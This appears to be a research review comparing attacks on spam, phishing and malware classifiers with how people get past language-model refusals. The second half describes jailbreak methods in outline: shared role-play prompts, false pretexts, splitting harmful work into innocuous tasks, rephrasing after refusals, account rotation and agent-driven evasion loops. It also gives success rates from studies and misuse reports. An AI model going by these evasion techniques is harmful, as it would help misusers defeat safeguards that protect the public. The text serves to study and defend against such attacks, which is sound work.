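The most important assumption is that the robust model stops the attacks that actually occur. Suppose instead that it stops only a share q of them beyond those that the ordinary model would have caught. The largest acceptable loss is then

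z = q·p·cₐ / ((1 − p)cₙ)

The table again uses p = 1%.

| Extra share of attacks stopped (q) | Acceptable loss if costs are equal | Acceptable loss if attacks cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 51 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 1 point |
| 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

If a company trains its phishing detector to resist faint noise, but phishers crop and blur logos instead, q may be close to zero. In that case, the company shouldn't give up any accuracy for that resistance, however expensive phishing is. Records of attackers' methods are therefore as important to the calculation as the number of attacks.

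Training costs raise the threshold further. According to Raff and colleagues, robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose this training costs an extra $100,000, every error costs $1, and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy. Under their original assumptions, the model saves 0.45 cents per input, so it has to process about 22 million inputs to recover the extra training cost.

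Companies rarely know p, but Raff and colleagues suggest estimating it by hand-checking a random sample of the model's decisions. Finding no attacks among 300 decisions would put p below about 1%, assuming the reviewers would recognize an attack. But p can rise quickly, so an estimate from the previous month would be of little use if someone had since published an easy way around the filter.

### The case for worst-case tests

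The usual argument for perfect-knowledge tests is that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs made this argument about military ciphers in 1883, and cryptographers still assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. Researchers recovered most of the rules in Chrome's filter even though Google had disguised them, which supports the argument. Google later protected Gmail's file-type model with a secret key, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle better because a company can replace a key that leaks.

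A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues considered it reasonable to design a defense for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defense that works only as long as attackers don't know how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that defenses should ideally withstand attackers with perfect knowledge, but thought it unfair to reject a paper just because it assumes an attacker who knows less. Grosse and colleagues add that a company can easily change its query limits, so a security assessment shouldn't depend on them.

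Another argument for worst-case tests is that they stay useful when attackers change their methods. This matters most when the defender can't respond quickly. As Gilmer and colleagues explain, an attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed pattern of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and retrain. This worked in the 2005 study of good words in spam, where retraining made both filters effective again. Retraining wouldn't help someone who receives a single malicious file from a spy.

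But a norm-bounded test covers the worst case only within the bound. In 2018, the strongest defense for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had withstood every attack that changed each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, and the defense failed on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well and typically took six queries. This attack required no gradients or other knowledge of the model, much like the random lines that image spammers had used against OCR twelve years earlier.

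The original result did not cover lines, so this doesn't make it wrong. But it undermines the assumption that a model that withstands a powerful attacker must also withstand a weak one. The weak attacker knew less about the model but had more freedom to change the picture.

The same problem affects a recent defense of worst-case testing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a neural network that detects intruders from network traffic. Small networks with few input features resisted gradient attacks best. The paper calls an attacker's perfect knowledge of such systems "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query them. It still assumes perfect knowledge, arguing that a design that works under harsh conditions should be even more valuable under realistic ones.

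This is convincing about the attacker's knowledge. But the attacker in the experiment also edits features directly and stays within a norm bound. A real intruder has to send actual traffic, which is harder, but may change it far more than the bound allows. The experiment doesn't show how well the small networks would perform against such traffic.

### A scientific probe that needs no criminal

Norm-bounded attacks can also be useful outside security. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini recalls that the 2013 and 2014 neural network research that made adversarial examples famous was about generalization, meaning how well a model handles inputs unlike those it learned from. Another line of research at the time studied security.

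The norm bound spares researchers from having to label new test inputs, because a picture with a small enough change keeps its old label. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the paper with Gilmer and others, had helped introduce the norm-bounded test earlier. According to the paper, he and his colleagues on that earlier work meant the test as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

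So far, that hope has mostly gone unmet. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defenses are more or less trained for the test itself and don't seem to withstand other kinds of change. Even progress on the toy problem was hard to measure, since later researchers showed that 18 published defenses were weaker than reported. But researchers did learn from this work that ordinary models, as Raff and colleagues describe it, tend to rely on correlations that help them predict correctly but have no causal connection to the answer, which is one reason robust models lose accuracy.

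Such weaknesses can matter even if nobody is attacking. Suppose a website tests thousands of headlines and keeps the ones its model predicts will be most popular. This favors headlines whose popularity the model overestimates, so the site unintentionally searches for the model's mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

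Carlini defends both kinds of research. He writes on one slide of his talk, "I don't care if a defense is robust", and explains that what matters is learning something new. But he mainly argues that researchers are now very good at generating adversarial examples and should move on to realistic threat models and real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Real systems also better expose the limits of existing methods, so even a researcher interested only in the science has a reason to study them.

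### Which of these claims conflict?

Much of the dispute is about what a paper may claim. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may test against attackers with perfect knowledge, but say that companies have limited budgets and can reasonably deal with common threats first. Raff and colleagues still see value in laboratory tests, but want realistic benchmarks as a separate line of work. Both positions are compatible with using norm-bounded attacks as a scientific tool. The critics object when a paper justifies these attacks by citing criminals who wouldn't use them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers either to choose a realistic attacker or to give a reason unrelated to security.

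The coauthors of that 2018 paper disagree about how a loss of accuracy affects security. Most argue that a model with more errors should be assumed to be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether they also work on other models. For instance, the fast gradient sign method checks only one point near each picture, but that point fools most undefended models.

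Each side is right about some attackers. A bulk spammer benefits from every ordinary error, while an attacker who must deliver one particular file needs a reliable way to make the model misclassify it. The record before 2022 contains far more attackers like the spammer, so the majority's warning seems more relevant to most spam and phishing filters.

Raff and colleagues put the probability of a perfect-knowledge attack at roughly zero for a typical company, while Grosse and colleagues found in their survey that 4.1% of respondents had systems that would allow one. They could both be right, because a system that allows such an attack won't necessarily face one. The survey figure is a measurement, though a rough one, whereas Raff and colleagues relied on their own judgment.

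### What had changed by 2026?

Several later studies meet some of the critics' demands. The 2023 work on flagged queries measured a constraint that real attackers face. In 2025, the attack on Gmail led Google to change a deployed model, and the large comparison of phishing detectors used real phishing pages. The 2026 study of intrusion detection kept the traditional attacker model but explicitly justified that choice.

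These examples can't show how common such practices have become, and neither can the review of 88 papers, which ends in 2021. Researchers also still use norm bounds for new purposes, such as the 2025 benchmark of AI agents that attack image defenses. A program can check such a limit automatically, but a person has to judge whether a blurred logo would still fool a bank's customers.

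## Did people who misused language models follow the same pattern?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. Most of the misusers on record got around refusals by copying a prompt from the internet, giving a false reason for asking, or rewording a request until the model accepted it. These methods are much simpler than the one Andy Zou and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, in which a program used the gradients of openly available models to compute jailbreaks (text that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse). Some of these jailbreaks also worked on commercial chatbots.

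### A year of shared jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. They came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks, identified mostly by labels that users had added. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

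The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups and described the 11 largest. The people who wrote these prompts generally asked the model to play a character without rules, claimed some special permission, or set the request in a fictional world. These are expert guesses, level 2 on the scale of effort. The writers needed a feel for how chatbots respond, but no knowledge of the model's internal settings.

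Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one of these refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Other users often discussed in the comments whether a prompt worked. This is probing by hand (level 3), with many users testing the prompts. The researchers say the persistent accounts "optimized" their prompts, but they don't report any program that chose the wording.

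The prompts worked well on the models of the time. Shen and colleagues combined 55 of them with 390 forbidden questions and asked each combination five times. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time with the average prompt and 99.8% of the time with the best one. Some jailbreaks backfired, as some spammers' tricks had. Models answered questions about political lobbying more often without a jailbreak, partly because some of the characters that jailbreaks told them to play wouldn't discuss the subject.

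An OpenAI update in November 2023 cut the success rate to below 10% for about 71% of the tested prompts. The researchers then changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised those prompts' success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update therefore seems to have relied partly on exact wording, much as image-spam fingerprints relied on exact pixels.

The collection is better evidence of how people wrote jailbreaks than of how criminals used them. Many people who shared prompts may have wanted amusement or fiction, and the forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice. The collection also leaves out methods that people kept private. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites. The smaller groups of prompts, which the researchers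 did not describe in detail, could also include computed strings.

### What the developers reported

The companies that run the models have published more direct evidence about criminals and spies. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the jailbreak attempts against its chatbot, Gemini, as basic and drawn from public prompts. State-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini but found no new techniques, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Computer Weekly reports that Google saw only a "handful" of jailbreak attempts. In one, a group pasted in public jailbreaks and added requests for code. Gemini wrote a script to convert data from one format to another, but refused to write it in a different programming language.

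False pretexts became more prominent in later reports. In November 2025, Google reported that misusers had posed as students and researchers. In February, Google (2026) said it had not seen state-backed groups attack frontier models directly. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a Chinese-backed group that used expert personas with Gemini while looking for vulnerabilities. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) classified similar role-play by another group as jailbreaking. The number of attacks therefore depends on whether a pretext counts as one. Honest users also tell chatbots to act as experts in the hope of better answers, so some of these personas may not have been attempts at evasion.

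Google also found that, in early 2026, people misusing frontier models had made no breakthrough in getting past the models' core security. They put considerable effort into getting accounts instead. One group tried a public script for registering premium accounts in bulk, and another pooled accounts from several companies.

According to OpenAI's reports, a refusal by one model also doesn't necessarily stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of misusers who appeared to use several models. For example, a probable Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again describes the use of different models at different stages of an operation. Operators may often do this simply because the models are good at different tasks,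 such as writing or making videos.

Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective" but said that criminals kept looking for ways around them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave the most detailed account of what happened after a model refused a request. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iranian malware developer, for example, made ten openly malicious requests, and Anthropic's model, Claude, refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks.

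The table sorts cases from Google and Anthropic by level of effort. "None" means that the misuser avoided the safeguards without changing the input.

| Case | What the misuser did | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed group using Gemini | Copied public jailbreaks | 1 or 2 | Gemini met one request and refused another |
| Group looking for flaws in routers | Invented an expert persona | 2 | No success rate published |
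| Iranian malware developer | Divided the work into harmless-looking tasks | 2 or 3 | More success than with direct requests |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Hid the purpose and divided the work | 2 or 3 | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| Police academy student in China | Asked again after a refusal | 3 | Obtained guidance naming ten citizens to target |
| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Negotiated milder wording | 3 | Continued building the platform |
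| AI lab seeking Claude's hidden reasoning | Tested more than 12,000 requests | 3 or 4 | Most failed, but the lab reused the rest |
| Platform for biology researchers | Sent refused requests to other models | None | Back within days of a ban |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Used stolen access keys | None | Ran a campaign for a month |

None of these misusers is known to have used gradients. The AI lab came closest to an optimized attack. It wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. Each of its 12,000 requests used a different technique, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. This resembles the 10,000 test messages that John Graham-Cumming sent to a spam filter in 2004. But Anthropic does not say whether a program used the results to design new requests, so the test may have been only manual probing on a very large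 scale. Anthropic has the logs of the requests, but it also competes with the labs it accuses.

These reports can't show how often misusers try to get past refusals. Google gives no total to compare with its "handful", and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. A separate Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity, but it includes only accounts the company knew enough about to analyze thoroughly.

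### What a developer can see

Developers report only the misuse they detect. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Public jailbreaks are probably among the easiest misuse to find, because developers can search for their text. Google's early finding that misusers mostly copied public prompts may partly reflect how easy those prompts are to detect.

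In the phishing study, reviewers could easily have overlooked faint computed noise in a screenshot. The problem is partly reversed for language models, because a meaningless string of characters stands out in a conversation more than a believable lie, which looks like honest work. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. Developers may therefore miss more of the simple tricks than of the computed strings. However, a program could also search among natural phrasings, and its results would look like text a person wrote.

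Developers have evidence that phishing investigators lacked, because someone who tests prompts on a company's chatbot sends every failed attempt to the company. A long search for a working prompt should therefore leave a long record. Misusers can obscure that record by using stolen API keys, which mix their requests with a legitimate customer's, or by buying access from a reseller that serves many people through the same accounts. Some services also don't store conversations.

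However, a jailbreak, unlike a phishing page, has no immediate victim who might report it, so outside confirmation is rare and usually concerns the later crime. For instance, in July 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of a method for attacking hotel Wi-Fi that a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had also used. The analysis supports Anthropic's description of the intrusions but doesn't confirm its account of how the group used Claude.

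### Cheap ways around a refusal

People can often get past chatbots, as they can spam filters, without using mathematics. Chatbots also give clearer feedback than Facebook or the phishing detector from July 2022. A chatbot usually refuses openly and at once, and may explain why. The user can then try again within seconds, so there is less need to compute an adversarial example.

A developer testing a model before release should therefore include the methods that misusers are known to have used, such as public jailbreaks, false pretexts and repeated requests after a refusal. A model that resists optimized strings but complies when a user lies about their purpose has the same kind of weakness as a phishing detector that resists faint noise but misses a blurred logo. Skilled human testers can also find jailbreaks that automated searches miss, so a developer has good reason to use both human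 testers and automated searches.

Projects split across several requests are harder to test for. A request for one ordinary part of a harmful project may itself be harmless. A model that answers it has not misjudged that request, just as a scanner does not misjudge the harmless page a cloaking kit shows it. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods whose requests for quotes and supplier lists each looked mundane. Training the model to recognize disguised requests would not have helped much in that case. The developer has to test whether its monitoring can connect the requests.

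Sometimes a user's intent is unclear even from the whole research project. Two researchers used Claude to design or catalog toxins, work that could have led to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through by design. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it had vetted.

### Accounts are a second barrier

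People who misuse commercial chatbots, like spammers on Facebook, face checks on their accounts and behavior. Someone who runs an automated search for jailbreaks may send thousands of requests that the model refuses, and each refusal makes the account look more suspicious. As with the image detectors, the risk of being flagged can matter more than the cost of a query.

But some misusers can replace accounts quickly. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic attributes a much larger campaign, which copied Claude's reasoning, to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The operators added the same instruction to every request, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, they moved to another. Like the pornographic advertisers on Chinese sites,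 they relied on access and volume rather than a new disguise for each input.

Tests on the model alone can't measure this barrier. Before release, a developer could also have testers keep trying after refusals and record how soon the monitoring stops them. Testing how quickly a banned tester can return would show how much a ban hinders an attacker.

### Getting an answer that works

A laboratory attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. A spammer has to get past the filter with a message that still sells something, and a person misusing a chatbot needs an answer that is correct and usable. Shen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or only describing the topic, so their figures measure whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would have worked.

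The difference is clearest in the most serious cases. The weapons developers in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

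Release tests should therefore measure how much a jailbroken model helps someone complete a harmful task. They should also cover any older models the developer still offers, because an attacker can switch to those when a newer one refuses.

### Open models give everyone the gradients

Criminals who wanted to compute gradients for a spam filter usually had to build a substitute model first. Many language models, however, have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and compute gradients in private, without an account that a provider could ban. It is therefore realistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of these models.

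The same access gives people who misuse models easier options than computing a jailbreak. They can retrain the model to stop refusing, or pick one that rarely refuses. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open model, answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak. A consultant who built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design the software, but the finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

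Gradients from an open model may be more useful in a transfer attack on a commercial model, which the misuser can't change. Developers of commercial models should therefore test them against jailbreaks computed on open models. Before releasing open weights, a developer should instead assume that some users will remove the refusals, and test what the model can do without them.

The scarcity of optimized phishing pages is weak evidence about either risk, because phishers seldom had the detector or, in Chrome's case, seldom needed to study it.

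### One person finds it, others copy it

Unlike a personal spam filter, a commercial chatbot runs the same model for a vast number of people, so a prompt that works for one person will often work for the others. It may also work on other models. Shen and colleagues took jailbreaks that people had written, mostly for ChatGPT, and tested them on four other companies' models. The best prompt for each model succeeded at least 91% of the time.

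People can use a jailbreak they lack the skill to find, because they can copy it from someone else. Phishing kits and the strings that fooled Cylance's antivirus product could also be copied, but a prompt is even easier to pass on. If one person used gradients to compute a jailbreak and a thousand others pasted it, a survey could correctly report that almost none of the misusers computed gradients, even though the rest relied on someone who did. The developers' reports described here include no such case, but the low skill of most misusers does not rule one out.

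Copying also helps developers, because once a jailbreak is public they can collect it and update the model for everyone, as OpenAI did in 2023. A secret jailbreak may last longer, which gives its finder a reason not to share it. Developers should assume that others will find and spread any jailbreak their own testers find. After fixing it, they should test reworded versions as well as the original, and keep testing after release.

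### When a model does the searching

The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to modify its malware until antivirus products no longer detected it. The agents checked whether security software detected the group's programs. If it did, they identified what had triggered the detection, changed it, rebuilt the program and checked again. The agents could run this cycle themselves, though people sometimes had to refine the workflow.

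In the Russian case, the detector's response guided the next version, which makes this an automated search without gradients (level 4) in a real incident. The agents may use something closer to judgment than the fixed rules of older search programs, but no person has to choose each change. The Justice Department's account of Scan4You, the scanning service for malware authors, did not show anyone automating such a cycle. Some malware in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) alters its code as it runs, but that alone does not count as a search because such changes, like the random dots in image spam, can produce variety without any feedback.

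If level 4 counts as optimization, at least one real attacker was optimizing against malware detectors by 2026. The case doesn't contradict the slogan about gradients, and it isn't evidence of what attackers did before 2022. The target was antivirus software, not a language model's refusals. But an agent that can revise malware after each detection could plausibly revise a prompt after each refusal, and in laboratory tests agents have already improved algorithms for computing jailbreaks. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly using systems of several autonomous agents instead of basic prompting.

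This makes hand-written tests a less useful guide to future attacks. Developers should also have capable agents search for jailbreaks, especially as agents reduce the engineering work that once favored simple tricks. They should report how many attempts the agents made, because a test with 100 attempts gives little indication of what an attacker could do with 10,000.

### When one success is enough

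Suppose that one attempt in a thousand gets past a system's safeguards. A spammer who sends 12,000 messages gets about 12 into inboxes and will probably earn nothing. Someone who tries 12,000 different jailbreaks may need only one that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.001, this chance passes 50% at 693 attempts and is above 99.99% at 12,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse similar ones. But even when the average success rate is low, a persistent person can still have a high chance of eventually succeeding.

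Most of the misuse in the developers' reports resembles spam. The operators of fake news sites and dating apps need a steady supply of text, so a safeguard that blocks most of their requests seriously hurts their business. The average success rate is therefore a sensible measure for them, but a poor one for someone seeking help with a biological weapon, because a single success could contribute to enormous harm. The record of spam and phishing includes hardly any attackers of this second kind, so it can't show what they would do.

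Even so, one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. The person also needs materials, laboratory skills and usually many more answers, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice. Tests for this kind of misuse should therefore follow a determined tester through an entire project, using the best jailbreak anyone has found. The argument for worst-case testing is much stronger here than for a spam filter, provided the worst case includes simple lies and the use of other models as well as optimized strings.
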